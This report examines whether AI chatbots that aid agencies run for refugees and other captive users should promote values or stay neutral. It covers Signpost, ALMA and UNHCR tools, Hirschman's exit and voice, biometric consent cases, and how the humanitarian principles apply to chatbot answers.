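# When AI services for refugees and other captive users should promote values or stay neutral

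## What AI services do refugees use, and where do values enter?

Displaced people are those whom war, persecution or disaster has forced from home, including refugees, asylum seekers and people who have fled to another part of their own country. Nearly 118 million people were displaced in mid-2026, according to figures the International Rescue Committee (2026) used in a July appeal to technology companies. They have to find shelter, papers, doctors and work in places whose rules they do not know. For about a decade, aid agencies have answered their questions through websites, Facebook pages and WhatsApp numbers, and some agencies now use AI language models to write part of the answers.

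A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of writing is likely to continue, and that its developers then train further to hold a conversation. It can explain in Farsi, at any hour, how to apply for a work permit. People also ask about marriage, religion, the war they fled and whether to go back, and the answers may convey a view of what is good or right. The deployer, the aid agency or government body that sets up the service and is responsible for it, has to decide whether such answers should promote a value or stay neutral. This choice matters more here than in an ordinary app because many users have nowhere else to go. Jeannie Annan heads research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), the aid organisation publicly known to have gone furthest with such tools. Annan (2026) writes in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI.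 Here’s why* that people in crisis have "the least power to refuse a technology".

### The services in late 2026

The IRC and another aid group, Mercy Corps, started Signpost in 2015, when Syrians, Afghans and Iraqis were crossing the Mediterranean to Greece and Italy. Heller, who led the project from 2020, recalls that agencies brought food, tents and medicine and treated information as an afterthought. Signpost's staff wrote articles on local services and procedures, published them under local names (InfoDigna in Mexico, for example), and answered people's messages one by one. The IRC counts more than 20 million users in nearly 30 countries and over 25 languages. Annan says nearly 591,000 people received one-to-one guidance. The staff who gave it, whom Signpost calls moderators, include many displaced people. These totals come from the organisation itself and are somewhat uncertain, since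 *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026), by Cisco, one of Signpost's funders, gives more than 20 countries and 12 languages.

The IRC began to pilot SignpostChat in Mexico in July 2026. The main argument for it is that a moderator can answer only so many messages in a day, and aid funding has shrunk by a quarter since 2024, by Annan's figure. All messages go into one shared queue, where an AI agent (a language model that can also take steps such as labelling or forwarding a message) tags the topic and estimates the risk. The agent then answers, answers and flags the exchange for a person to review later, or passes a sensitive case straight to a person. According to Cisco, a funder, most people now get a first reply in under ten seconds, where they used to wait hours or days. Cisco also describes a mother, grandmother and child, newly arrived in Mexico City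 with no money, who found a large shelter the same day. These results don't show how often the agent's answers are wrong.

ALMA, short for AI for Life Mapping and Assistance, serves people who have already reached the United States. The International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2025) launched it on WhatsApp on 10 November 2025, in English, Spanish, Swahili and Dari/Farsi. It covers documents, benefits, jobs, housing, money, and "rights and responsibilities", but does not offer legal advice or an emergency line. According to the IRC's *AI for Life Mapping Assistance “Alma” Data and Privacy Policy* (2025), IRC staff write the core lessons, while models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer users' own questions and adapt tone and content to what each user has disclosed. ALMA sends short lessons and questions for reflection, and one of its aims is to teach newcomers "what is required of them as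 residents". This makes it closer to a course than a help desk, so it has more room to teach values than a service that looks up shelter addresses.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has been slower to automate answers. Its Asia-Pacific bureau worked with the agency's innovation service to build CareLine, a tool that processes the thousands of emails refugees and asylum seekers send every month. CareLine finds likely duplicates, sorts requests into categories and helps staff decide which to take first. It also confirms that messages have arrived, but staff answer the questions. According to UNHCR's *CareLine* (2026), staff also make every decision about an individual.

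More direct tools are coming. In a July explainer, UNHCR (2026) announced an AI feature for its network of help sites that will ask users for their country of origin and country of asylum, then direct them to the right pages in their language. The agency is also developing a Digital Gateway, a portal for registration, case information, financial assistance and appointments, with an assistant to guide people through services, rights and procedures. Refugees can ignore a help page more easily than the portal that holds their case file. In Paraguay, UNHCR already offers refugees an assistant that drafts business plans. In *AI can help protect forcibly displaced* (2026), UNHCR promised that any model it deploys will include human verification, which is simple enough when AI sorts emails but much harder in a live conversation.

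There are also smaller services, some of which avoid language models on purpose. The Mixed Migration Centre's *SAMI*, a chatbot for people on the move, began its rollout in Colombia on 25 March 2026. The French aid group Solidarités International runs the SOLIS bot in Lebanon as a decision tree, in which users pick from menus and receive messages that staff have written and approved. The American Red Cross built its chatbot Clara in a similar way. Pierluigi, de France and Weiss report in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities* that a significant share of SOLIS users preferred the bot to a human on certain topics.

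### One question, step by step

Signpost has published more about how its service works than most. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer*, which describes the 2024 design, follows Abbas, a 29-year-old user in Baghdad who asks over WhatsApp how to get a passport in Iraq.

The message first goes to a router, which identifies the type of request, a step called intent classification. Abbas might want contact details, a service, or a person to talk to (Signpost was still building that last route). The router classifies the message as a request for information and extracts the search words "get", "passport" and "iraq".

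Software then turns those words into an embedding, a list of numbers that places a text close to others with a similar meaning. Signpost had already done the same with its map of services and almost 30,000 of its own articles. The system can find the relevant ones by comparing lists using cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, this is *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The system then copies out the highest-scoring passages, a step called retrieval. The whole method, in which a model writes its answer from the retrieved passages, is known as retrieval-augmented generation.

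Next the system assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts to write. The prompt contains Abbas's question, the retrieved passages, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the deployer that accompanies every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Signpost's system prompt had 166 rules.

Before Abbas sees the model's draft answer, a guardrail compares it with 58 further rules, one at a time. A guardrail is a separate check that scores, blocks or rewrites a model's answer against a written policy. Signpost calls this list of rules its "Constitutional AI". If the draft breaks a rule, the tool redrafts or cuts it. Abbas then receives the result, with its sources at the bottom, a few seconds after he asked.

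Many of the rules concern accuracy, such as one that requires the model to admit it does not know when none of the articles answers the question. Others openly express values. One of the 166 reads "The AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else". Another requires the model to "actively work to be non-judgemental". A third forbids discrimination against the user, or anyone the user mentions, based on traits that include religion, ethnicity, political affiliation, sexual orientation and gender identity. One of the 58 requires the AI to be "understanding of different types of people and cultural difference", and another requires it to discourage self-harm and alert a human at once.

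These rules can conflict. Suppose an uncle asks how to keep his gay nephew away from the family. A reply that avoids all judgement of the uncle may fail the nephew, and the explainer ranks neither duty above the other. Deciding what counts as "harm" also requires some idea of what is good for people. The rule on self-harm openly requires the AI to go beyond giving information and encourage the user to choose life. Few would object, but the service is still promoting a value. The drafting was also rough in places, such as a rule that the AI must never invent sources "unless specifically instructed to".

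Signpost's standard for a good answer, by contrast, favours restraint. *The Signpost AI Quality Framework* counts a reply as safe only if it contains no personal opinions, stereotypes or political statements. It also rules out "directive language", a ban that came from protection officers, the staff who look after users' safety, after they noticed the bots issuing commands. The framework's example of acceptable wording is that contacting a certain organisation "would be a good first step", which is gentler than an order but still recommends a course of action.

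### From drafts to direct answers

In the early pilots, the chatbots drafted replies for staff. By November 2024, Signpost was testing them in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, in 11 languages, and sending complex or sensitive queries to people (Associated Press, 2024). According to Annan, moderators and protection officers scored the answers over six months on whether they were safe, centred on the user and sensitive to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. The International Rescue Committee rounds the pass rate to roughly 75% in its review of two years of AI work. Because about one answer in four still failed, a person checked every reply, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model.

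The 75% figure does not separately measure how often the model introduced values into its replies. The safety standard covers confidentiality and hate speech as well as the ban on political statements, and the overall score also includes tone and clarity. An answer that took sides in a war and an answer that was merely cold would both count as failures.

In its roadmap for 2025, Signpost planned to establish when the AI could answer users directly. The plan included a classification of possible harms, a bot to assess risk, a go/no-go procedure for each deployment, and an automatic evaluator meant to cut the time staff spend on scoring by 80%. That same year, the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, European governments moved money to defence, and Signpost's separate technical team merged with another inside the IRC. The IRC now builds agents for particular jobs, each with a defined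 role, limits on what it may draw on, and its own safety rules. It has piloted Signpost's agents in eight countries. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a profile on the site of data.org, which helped to pay for the work, gives the number of people served as 9,202, so the AI has so far reached a tiny part of Signpost's audience.

The counts of 166 and 58 rules are from the 2024 design, and later accounts describe agents by their roles and handover points instead. The larger change is that most users in Mexico see the agent's first reply before any moderator does, whereas in the early pilots a moderator saw every reply first. Moderators therefore can't remove an unintended value from that first reply before those users read it.

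### Where values get in

Values can enter this chain at five points: the model's training, the system prompt, the choice of articles, the guardrail, and the rules on refusal and handover.

The deployer has the least control over training. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers choose the text a model learns from and then adjust its behaviour using human ratings. This shapes what the model tends to treat as polite, harmful or open to dispute. Pierluigi and colleagues point out that most of the text is Western and in English. An agency that switches to another supplier's model may change those tendencies without changing its own rules.

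Deployers write the values they are willing to name in the system prompt, so it is the easiest point to inspect if they publish it. A rule's effect is harder to inspect because it depends on how the model's training leads it to interpret words like "respect" and "harm".

People tend to overlook the choice of articles as a point where values enter. Signpost's model was supposed to answer only from its library, so gaps in the library became gaps in the answers. If a library had thirty articles on programmes that help people return home and two on how to appeal a refused asylum claim, every answer from it might be accurate, but its readers would still learn far more about leaving than about staying. The effect is stronger in smaller libraries. Cole's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a prototype from 2023–24 for asylum seekers in Turkey that drew on little more than 120 questions and answers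 about rights, duties and procedures. In menu bots such as SOLIS and Clara, a language model's training no longer shapes the answers, but the choice of content still does, because staff decide every sentence a user can receive.

A guardrail acts on a finished draft and can remove a slur or a view that the deployer finds awkward. The user sees only what is left. Deployers can also check what users write. The IRC keeps ALMA's chat logs and scans them for "inappropriate, harmful, or policy-violating content", but someone in the family may define an inappropriate question differently from the IRC.

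Values also enter through the limits on what a chatbot will handle. In an example the IRC showed the Associated Press, a woman from El Salvador was travelling through Mexico to the United States with her son, and the bot gave her a list of nearby shelters and services. The IRC added that it does not facilitate migration, but where to draw the line between helping someone during a journey and helping them make it is a matter of policy. Deciding when to hand a conversation to a human involves a similar judgement. A rule that sends every message about a marriage dispute to a protection officer treats the dispute as a possible danger, while the user may regard it as a family matter.

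### Informing people and promoting values

Arguments about these services often get muddled because "giving information" can mean four different kinds of reply. The table shows each one for an invented case in which a newly arrived father asks about hitting his son as a punishment.

| Kind of reply | What it does | What the father would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | Reports something that evidence can confirm or refute | What researchers have found about children whose parents hit them |
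| Rights information | Sets out what the law entitles people to or forbids, without urging a choice | Whether the law there forbids it, and what the authorities may do |
| Even-handed answer | Sets out the main positions on a contested question without favouring one | How parents, doctors and religious teachers who disagree argue their case |
| Value promotion | Aims to make the user hold a value or act on it, beyond informing | Reasons to stop, a request to try something else, a reminder next week |

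The categories in the table are not always easy to separate. A deployer could promote a value using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include and how often to repeat them. A single warning about the law on hitting children is rights information, but repeating it at the end of every message about family life to change how newcomers bring up their children is value promotion, even though no sentence in it urges anything. The difference lies in the purpose of the design, which a user who sees one answer at a time is unlikely to detect.

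An even-handed answer also depends on someone first deciding that the question is contested. Nobody presents both sides on whether cholera spreads through dirty water. The father and the deployer may disagree about whether hitting a child is a settled question like that one or a contested one, as political questions are.

### Five test questions

The rest of this report uses five invented questions as tests, all of which a displaced person might type into a chat window. Developers have begun to expect such material. For example, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study on Mozilla.ai's blog, deliberately includes war and political repression in its scenarios.

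- A man who has fled a war asks who is to blame for it.
- A woman writes that her husband forbids her to work, and asks what she can do.
- A father writes that he plans to marry off his daughter, who is 16, and asks how to go about it.
- An asylum seeker whose claim has failed asks whether to go home.
- A mother asks whether her religion permits contraception.

These questions are hard for different reasons. Answering the one about the war could break Signpost's ban on political statements, yet parts of it, such as who crossed a border on what date, are matters of record. The law may support the woman whose husband forbids her to work, but she will still be living with him after the chat ends. The daughter has the most at stake in the question about the marriage, but someone else is asking it.

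The failed asylum seeker needs facts about safety and the law, but has asked for advice. The deployer may also have an interest in the reply, most obviously if it is the government that rejected the claim. The mother's question is about doctrine, so she could learn from a library of accurate health articles which methods work and where to get them, and still not have an answer.

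## What makes a user captive, and why does it matter?

The mother who asks about contraception may also know a nurse, a religious teacher or a second chatbot she could ask. If she does, a slanted answer from one service can do her only limited harm. A captive user lacks that protection, because a captive user cannot leave a service, or refuse it, without serious cost. (Courts use a related phrase, "captive audience", for people who cannot avoid a speaker's message.)

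The economist Albert Hirschman published the standard account of leaving in 1970. He argued that when an organisation gets worse, the people who rely on it can respond with exit or voice. Exit means they stop buying the product or give up their membership. Voice means they complain, petition or protest in the hope of changing the organisation. Loyalty makes people slower to exit and more willing to try voice first. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that the original account had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money.

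A customer with many apps to choose from can delete an assistant they find preachy and install another within minutes. A refugee may find that only one service works in Rohingya or Tigrinya, or may have no mobile data left to look for another. An asylum seeker may fear that ignoring the official assistant will harm their claim.

Losing a user also affects an aid agency less than it affects a company, which loses money when a customer leaves. Donors, not refugees, pay for an aid agency's chatbot, so the agency loses no money when a user gives up on it and may even have a shorter queue. The agency might notice a drop in the user numbers it reports to donors, but it would not learn why they fell.

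### The argument from consumer choice

One defence of assistants with a definite outlook appeals to choice. A company may build a religious assistant, or one that nags its users to exercise, much as a newspaper may have an editorial line. Nobody has to use it. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Users can tell which values an assistant promotes.
2. They can choose among several assistants with different values.
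3. They can switch at little cost.
4. If people could easily have switched and did not, the developer does them no wrong by promoting those values.

Even ordinary customers probably can't tell what an assistant promotes, since they see only one answer at a time. The assumption that users can easily switch is false for captive users in particular, who often have no alternative at all. The moral principle at the end of the list may be sound, but it does not apply to them.

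A deployer that loses this defence may still promote a value if it can justify that value in some other way, for instance by showing that a child is in danger. Saying nothing also does more harm when users are captive. If the only chatbot that works in the mother's language declines to discuss contraception, she may never get an answer, while an ordinary customer would ask elsewhere.

### The parts of captivity

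How captive a user is depends on at least five things: what alternatives they have, how hard it is to leave, how much they depend on the provider for aid or legal status, whether they can complain, and whether they can verify an answer. These can vary independently, so assessing them one at a time helps.

Whether a user has alternatives depends as much on having a phone as on the number of services. The Mixed Migration Centre's *Information and Technology* reports on surveys of refugees and migrants between January 2021 and June 2026. In Latin America, 73% had a smartphone, while in Eastern and Southern Africa, 39% had no working phone. Owning a phone may not be enough. For *Digital access and connectivity in South Sudan*, the mobile operators' trade body GSMA and its partners studied four places that host refugees. High cost was the top reason for limited internet use, at 71%.

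Captive users may also lack privacy. GSMA's *Closing the digital divide for refugee women* points out that refugee women often rely on a shared household phone or a male relative's smartphone. If the woman whose husband forbids her to work is typing on his phone, a second chatbot is no safer for her than the first, because he could read either conversation.

A person who leaves a service may lose a place in a queue or a record of earlier conversations, or have to pay for the data needed to search elsewhere. *Connecting Refugees*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes many families as still choosing between data and basic needs.

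Dependence concerns what the provider controls besides the AI service. Bangladesh bars the Rohingya in its camps from working, so most of what they eat comes from aid. According to Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026), the 1.2 million people there each received $12 a month until April 2026, when the World Food Programme introduced a tiered system that cut the amount for hundreds of thousands of them. Someone in that position could feel unable to stop using an information chatbot if the same agency's logo is on the chatbot and the ration card, even if they would lose nothing directly by stopping.

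Whether people can complain depends on who receives the complaint, whether the recipient can change anything, and what people risk by complaining. Pierluigi and colleagues warn that when a chatbot becomes the only way to give feedback, people have to use a machine to be heard. They want people to be able to reach a human aid worker whenever a request concerns a right, protection or a sensitive situation. Access to a human matters especially for complaints about values, because a chatbot that sorts messages by topic may have no category for "your answers insult my religion".

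People who can't verify an answer may not know that they have reason to leave or complain. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a test in which an Iranian in Milan asks how many days there are to appeal a refused asylum claim. Three models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, with inconsistencies between their Farsi and English answers. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small) are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the user would still need a way to check the answer. A lawyer can look up a deadline, but a slant in values, like that of the library with more on return than on appeals, is harder to check.

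### Four users compared

The people in this table are invented. The camp resident can't legally work and shares a phone. The urban refugee has a smartphone, a data plan and an undecided asylum claim. The prisoner has a tablet from the one company the prison has hired, with no open internet connection. The benefit claimant is a citizen who must claim through a government website with a built-in assistant.

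| | Camp resident | Urban refugee | Prisoner | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Neighbours, aid workers, sometimes a borrowed phone | Search engines, chatbots, migrant groups | Visitors, letters, other prisoners | Plenty for advice, none for making the claim |
| Cost of leaving | Slower access to help | Low for general questions, high for the case file | Loss of messages, courses and entertainment | Late or missing payments |
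| Dependence on the provider | Food, shelter, registration | Legal status | Almost everything | Income |
| Ability to complain | Weak, often to the agency that provides the aid | Some, through lawyers and charities, with fear for the claim | Formal, with fear of reprisal | Appeals, courts, elected representatives |
| Ability to verify | Poor | Fair, if language allows | Poor | Good |

Prisoners have the least freedom to look elsewhere, but they may have more legal recourse than camp residents. A prisoner can often sue the prison, whereas UN agencies generally have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. A camp resident who objects to what a UN agency's chatbot teaches may therefore have to rely on that agency's own complaints system.

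The claimant can use any chatbot on the market but is still captive to the government's, because no other website can pay the benefit. If the government's assistant added remarks about the dignity of work to every reply about a payment, access to ChatGPT would help little. But claimants can check, in their own language, what the assistant tells them, and they can vote. The urban refugee is similarly free to look things up but has less protection against the authority that decides the claim.

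Captivity can also vary by question. The urban refugee is close to an ordinary customer when asking who is to blame for a war, but close to the camp resident when asking about the status of their claim. A deployer that labels a whole population "captive" or "free" will miss this difference. Adding the five parts into a single score would also hide it, since having ten other chatbots does not make up for depending on one office for food.

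### Consent when refusal costs too much

A deployer might reply that users agreed to the service. Most of the evidence on how meaningful such agreement is comes from biometrics (identifying people by their fingerprints, irises or faces), which aid agencies adopted well before chatbots.

Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, coined the word "technocolonialism" for the wider pattern. In *Technocolonialism*, Madianou argues that digital innovation, humanitarian structures and market forces together renew colonial relationships of dependency and entrench the unequal power between refugees and agencies. Madianou (2021) extended the critique to chatbots, including a therapy bot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The refugees number over a million, but the bot's makers reportedly piloted it on 60 people, "mostly men and boys". The narrower point about consent rests on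 fieldwork, and readers can accept it without accepting the comparison with empire.

Madianou and Hill (2025), in *Digital Identity, Datafication and Epidermalisation in a Refugee Camp*, studied Mae La, a camp of more than 37,700 people in Thailand, through 174 interviews, group discussions and observation. To buy food there, a refugee stands in front of a shopkeeper's phone to be scanned. If the scan matches the stored image by at least 70%, the system deducts the price from that person's monthly aid. Most people the researchers spoke to said nobody had explained the various biometric systems to them. Nobody offered them an alternative or a way to opt out, so refusing to register meant refusing aid. The scheme did have advantages over the old one, under which people queued for hours and carried home a month's rice, about 25 kilograms for an average family.

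In May 2023, UNHCR began compulsory biometric registration in two camp areas in Bangladesh, and some refugees who refused lost their food aid. Rohingya Khobor's *Biometric Aid Cutoff* reports that roughly 400 individuals refused and were removed from the aid lists, while more than 1.13 million complied. MINA (2025), a news agency, gives 300 to 400 families, which would be several times as many people, and adds that they also lost cooking fuel and access to clinics. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that the families said they never received proper consent forms in Bangla or Rohingya and complained to four UN human rights experts. UNHCR replied that its data protection met international standards and that it tells refugees how it will use their data. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families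 off food aid list* says UNHCR's own review found no grounds for treating those who refused differently from everyone else.

*No Fingerprint, No Food*, a 2025 commentary in The Diplomat, asks how consent under threat of hunger can be voluntary. It quotes UNHCR's own 2015 policy, which requires consent to be "freely given, informed and specific". An agency with too little food can reasonably want an accurate list of who needs it. That is a reason to make registration compulsory, but an agency that does so can't also rely on people's consent.

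The refusers had grounds for their fear. In 2018, Rohingya leaders called a three-day strike over new identity cards, as Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps* describes. Shops closed, and refugees who worked for aid groups stayed home from their jobs. They also urged agencies not to share their biometric data with Myanmar, the state they had fled. Despite this large, organised protest, Bangladesh's government gave Myanmar data that UNHCR had collected. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) accused the agency of failing to obtain proper consent. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said it had explained every purpose of the exercise and obtained consent.

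These cases concern fingerprints and faces. They are a closer guide to UNHCR's planned portal, which would put an assistant alongside registration and financial assistance, than to a chatbot that lists shelters and has no control over who gets food. The 1.13 million people who registered may have been content, resigned or afraid, and the total doesn't show which. High user numbers at a refugee help service are equally poor evidence that its users accept the values in its answers.

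However, people who depend on a service can still agree to use it willingly. Research by Julia Camargo and Amanda Alencar in Forced Migration Review (2024) challenges simple accounts of what displaced Venezuelans think about biometrics. Work by Nyi Nyi Kyaw, also in Forced Migration Review (2024), covers refugees in Thailand who use counter-surveillance. Some people's preference for Solidarités International's bot over its staff was presumably sincere.

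### Asking ChatGPT instead

These users may be less captive than this section has suggested so far. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* states that displaced people turn to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often with sensitive questions they hesitate to ask a humanitarian chatbot. The paper gives no usage figures, but if it is right, people are going outside agency services for the questions where values matter most.

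*Young Refugees’ and Asylum-Seekers’ Uses and Perceptions of AI* (Imoukhuede, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes research with 29 people aged 8 to 18 in Newcastle, England. Several used ChatGPT as a search engine even after the researchers suggested an ordinary one, and one girl asked it about "things she has been thinking about in life". Their trust in AI varied, and one boy worried that it sometimes "plants an answer in the mind of a person" without the person knowing. Most believed that governments make AI, so a young refugee who distrusts governments may not see ChatGPT as independent of them.

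Jenia Yudytska, a researcher, helps run two Telegram groups for Ukrainians in Austria, with about 3,700 and 8,300 members, and describes ChatGPT's arrival there in *Digital mutual aid among migrants, in the shadow of ChatGPT* (Language on the Move, 2026). One woman got a ChatGPT answer saying that the law obliged her to have health insurance, which is true in Germany but not in Austria. Another answer cited Vienna's official website for a rule that Ukrainians must hand in their old refugee cards, but the site says they don't have to. Users need to read German to catch such errors, and many had turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't. The groups offer an alternative, with volunteers who can argue back, but the extra work of correcting ChatGPT has made Yudytska want to quit.

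General-purpose chatbots therefore make users less captive, mostly by adding alternatives. They help a little with verification, since a user can compare two answers but can't tell from a disagreement which is right. They don't reduce dependence, because ChatGPT can't restore a ration or correct a case file. They may also be less of an alternative than they seem. ALMA also uses OpenAI's models, so a user who switches from it to ChatGPT escapes the IRC's instructions and lessons but may meet the same tendencies from training.

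Of the people in the test questions, the man who asks who is to blame for the war gains most, because he can compare several accounts. The mother may gain less. One boy in Newcastle found ChatGPT right about everything "except for religious questions". The asylum seeker can look up the general law on appeals, but still depends on the authorities to find out what is in the file.

Hirschman saw a further danger when only some users leave. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality may move their children to private schools, and the school loses its most effective critics. Officials may even welcome the drop in complaints. Refugees who have smartphones and data and speak a widely used language can leave an agency's chatbot most easily, and they are probably also best placed to complain about it. In Uganda, only about a quarter of refugee women use the internet, compared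 with about half of refugee men, according to GSMA. If the men take their questions to ChatGPT, the agency will hear fewer objections, and the women who reach its service will have less help in changing it.

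## What do humanitarian principles require of an AI service?

An agency that seldom hears complaints needs something else to limit what its chatbot tells people. Aid agencies already say they follow four principles: humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. The people who drafted these principles had medical care and food deliveries in mind, so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation.

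### Where the principles come from

The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement proclaimed seven principles in 1965. Four of them have since become the foundation of aid work well beyond the Red Cross, according to *Upholding humanitarian principles in the age of echo chambers* (2026), a chapter of the World Disasters Report by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The middle column of the table follows *Humanitarian principles* (2025), an entry in the emergency handbook of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The right-hand column applies each principle to a chatbot.

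| Principle | What it asks of aid workers | What it could ask of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Save lives, relieve suffering, uphold dignity | When a father asks how to marry off his daughter, treat her safety as part of the question |
| Impartiality | Help according to need alone, whatever a person's race, nationality, gender, religion, politics or class | Answer as fully in Tigrinya as in English |
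| Neutrality | Take no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies | Leave the man who asks about the war to decide who is to blame |
| Independence | Keep aid free from political, economic and military objectives | Keep a government that wants refugees to leave from writing the answer about going home |

The UN General Assembly adopted humanity, neutrality and impartiality as principles in resolution 46/182 of 1991, which created the present system of UN aid. It added independence only in 2003, in resolution 58/114. *It's all relative* (Sharpe, 2023), a legal history of the principles, explains that independence had no obvious place in an organisation made up of governments that responds to them.

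In 1994, between the two resolutions, the Red Cross and a group of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote a ten-article Code of Conduct for disaster relief. Article 3 bars signatories from using aid to further a political or religious standpoint. Article 4 commits them to trying not to act as instruments of government foreign policy, and article 5 commits them to respecting culture and custom. Several hundred NGOs have adopted the Code.

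Sharpe's main conclusion is that the principles have no single legal force or meaning, because each organisation takes them from a different source. The Red Cross takes them from its statutes and the UN from its resolutions. NGOs have no general duty to follow them (Barber and Bowden, 2023, *Rethinking the role of humanitarian principles in armed conflict*), though many adopt them voluntarily or because a donor insists. UNHCR's planned portal therefore falls under all four principles from the start, while the IRC's chatbots fall under whichever principles the IRC has accepted. A ministry that runs an assistant for newcomers cannot credibly claim to be independent of government, so the limits on it have to come mostly from law.

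### What neutrality leaves an agency free to say

An AI service can have values and still be neutral in the humanitarian sense, because the principle of neutrality has a narrow purpose. Barber and Bowden describe the four humanitarian principles as a way to assure the parties to a war that aid will not interfere in the fighting or give their opponent an advantage. The IFRC ranks humanity and impartiality first, as the substance of aid work, and treats neutrality and independence as practical tools for reaching people and winning acceptance from all sides. On this view, an agency that withholds a warning from someone in danger to stay neutral defeats the purpose of neutrality.

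UNHCR's handbook accordingly commits the agency to both neutrality and a rights-based approach. A chatbot can tell the father the legal age of marriage, and can tell a woman beaten by soldiers where to find a doctor and how to report the soldiers. It need not treat the beating as open to debate. Neutrality does affect how an agency pursues abuses. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners of war, usually raises abuses in private with the authorities responsible.

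The word "ideological" is hard to apply because a government can call almost anything ideological, including a woman's right to work or the claim that a war is going on. If neutrality covered every disputed subject, any party could silence a service by starting a dispute. A service can avoid much of this problem by reporting what the law is and citing its source, though even that may be awkward in a civil war. Two rival authorities may each issue passports, and a service that calls one of them "the government" is taking a position. A useful answer tells the user which office issues which document and which borders accept it.

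Silence also has drawbacks. The IFRC warns that people often misread careful, non-political communication as indifference or even complicity, and that harmful rumours spread while agencies are still checking facts. If a chatbot declined every question about a war, users would have to rely on those rumours to learn which roads are mined.

### Strict neutrality and solidarity

A food convoy has to pass checkpoints. If the commander at a checkpoint believes that the agency favours the enemy, the food does not arrive, and people who had no say in the agency's opinions go hungry. A chatbot is vulnerable too, because it needs staff in the country, clinics willing to appear in its listings, and a phone network that the authorities could cut off. The agency might lose all of these over one screenshot of its bot blaming the government for a massacre, even if the claim is true.

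Users also need to trust the service. The same Arabic-language service may have to help people who fled a government and people who fled its opponents. Someone who finds that the bot takes the other side's view of the war may not trust it with a question about insulin. Soldiers at a checkpoint may also search a user's phone and find the chat history, so an answer that assigns blame could put the user in more danger than the agency. This is perhaps the best reason for restraint, since it doesn't depend on the agency's own interests.

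The opposing tradition holds that neutrality can help whoever is stronger. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is the best-known example of an organisation that both treats patients and speaks publicly about what it has seen, a practice it calls *témoignage*, or bearing witness. In 1985 Ethiopia expelled MSF's French section after the section denounced the forced resettlement of famine victims. According to Sharpe, MSF considered giving up neutrality but kept it, while Oxfam's principles include only impartiality and independence.

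Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics who once headed policy at the ICRC, goes further, arguing that neutrality suits some organisations but that a person can be a good humanitarian without it. People who carry medicine to villages under a regime they are resisting have taken a side, but Slim still considers their work humanitarian and worth supporting. Barber and Bowden describe such "solidarity" or "resistance" groups in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, and warn that donors who insist on neutrality may miss the chance to support them.

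The main support for this argument comes from Syria. The UN and the ICRC generally continued to deliver aid in government-held areas, even while the government kept them out of opposition-held areas. Agencies that stayed neutral in what they said were, in effect, supplying one side's territory. Barber and Bowden say that the government turned such compromises to its advantage.

Defenders of strict neutrality can point to Ethiopia, where MSF's French section could no longer treat its patients because it had spoken out. An organisation that visits prisoners on both sides needs the consent of both armies, though local resistance groups may manage without it. Solidarists can answer that access to only one side was never impartial, so an agency that stays silent to keep that access may be giving up impartiality, which matters in itself, for neutrality, which is only a means.

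Both arguments, however, concern what an agency says publicly. MSF addressed its statement about resettlement to governments and the public, who could ignore it without losing anything. A chatbot's answer reaches one person, who may depend on the agency for food. The Code of Conduct similarly preserves an NGO's right to hold political or religious opinions, but forbids it to make its help depend on whether recipients share them. An agency could therefore publish a report that blames a government for a famine and still keep the accusation out of its chatbot's replies about ration cards.

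A group that runs an openly partisan service may do little harm if its users have five services to choose from, and it may offer knowledge that the neutral ones lack. But if it runs the only service in their language, its users are captive and would have to read its politics to find a clinic.

### Respect for custom and equal treatment of women

Under Article 5 of the Code, agencies should respect custom, but impartiality requires them to help people regardless of gender. In a camp where custom keeps women indoors, widows may go without food if agencies follow that custom when they organize the food queue.

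In *Gender, inclusion and humanitarian principles in conflict contexts*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Pinnington (2023) argues that promoting gender equality is fundamentally in line with the principle of humanity, since both aim to relieve suffering and preserve dignity. As a recent example of how hard this is in practice, Pinnington gives Afghanistan, where the Taliban barred Afghan women from working for NGOs in December 2022. Male staff often can't visit women at home, so agencies that complied risked no longer reaching half the people they were there to help, while agencies that refused risked having to stop work.

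An agency can promote equality by making sure that women receive the same help as men, or by trying to change what people believe about women. Impartiality requires equal help, so the woman whose husband forbids her to work should get a full answer about the law, jobs, childcare and places where she could talk to someone safely, whether or not he would approve. But impartiality does not by itself justify sending her a series of messages meant to persuade her that she ought to work.

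Pinnington's argument from humanity could extend to changing beliefs, because equal help sometimes fails without that change. If a woman's husband takes her phone away, a full answer is no use to her. We need evidence from past programmes, including those on gender in camps, to judge whether an agency can change a husband's mind and at what risk to his wife.

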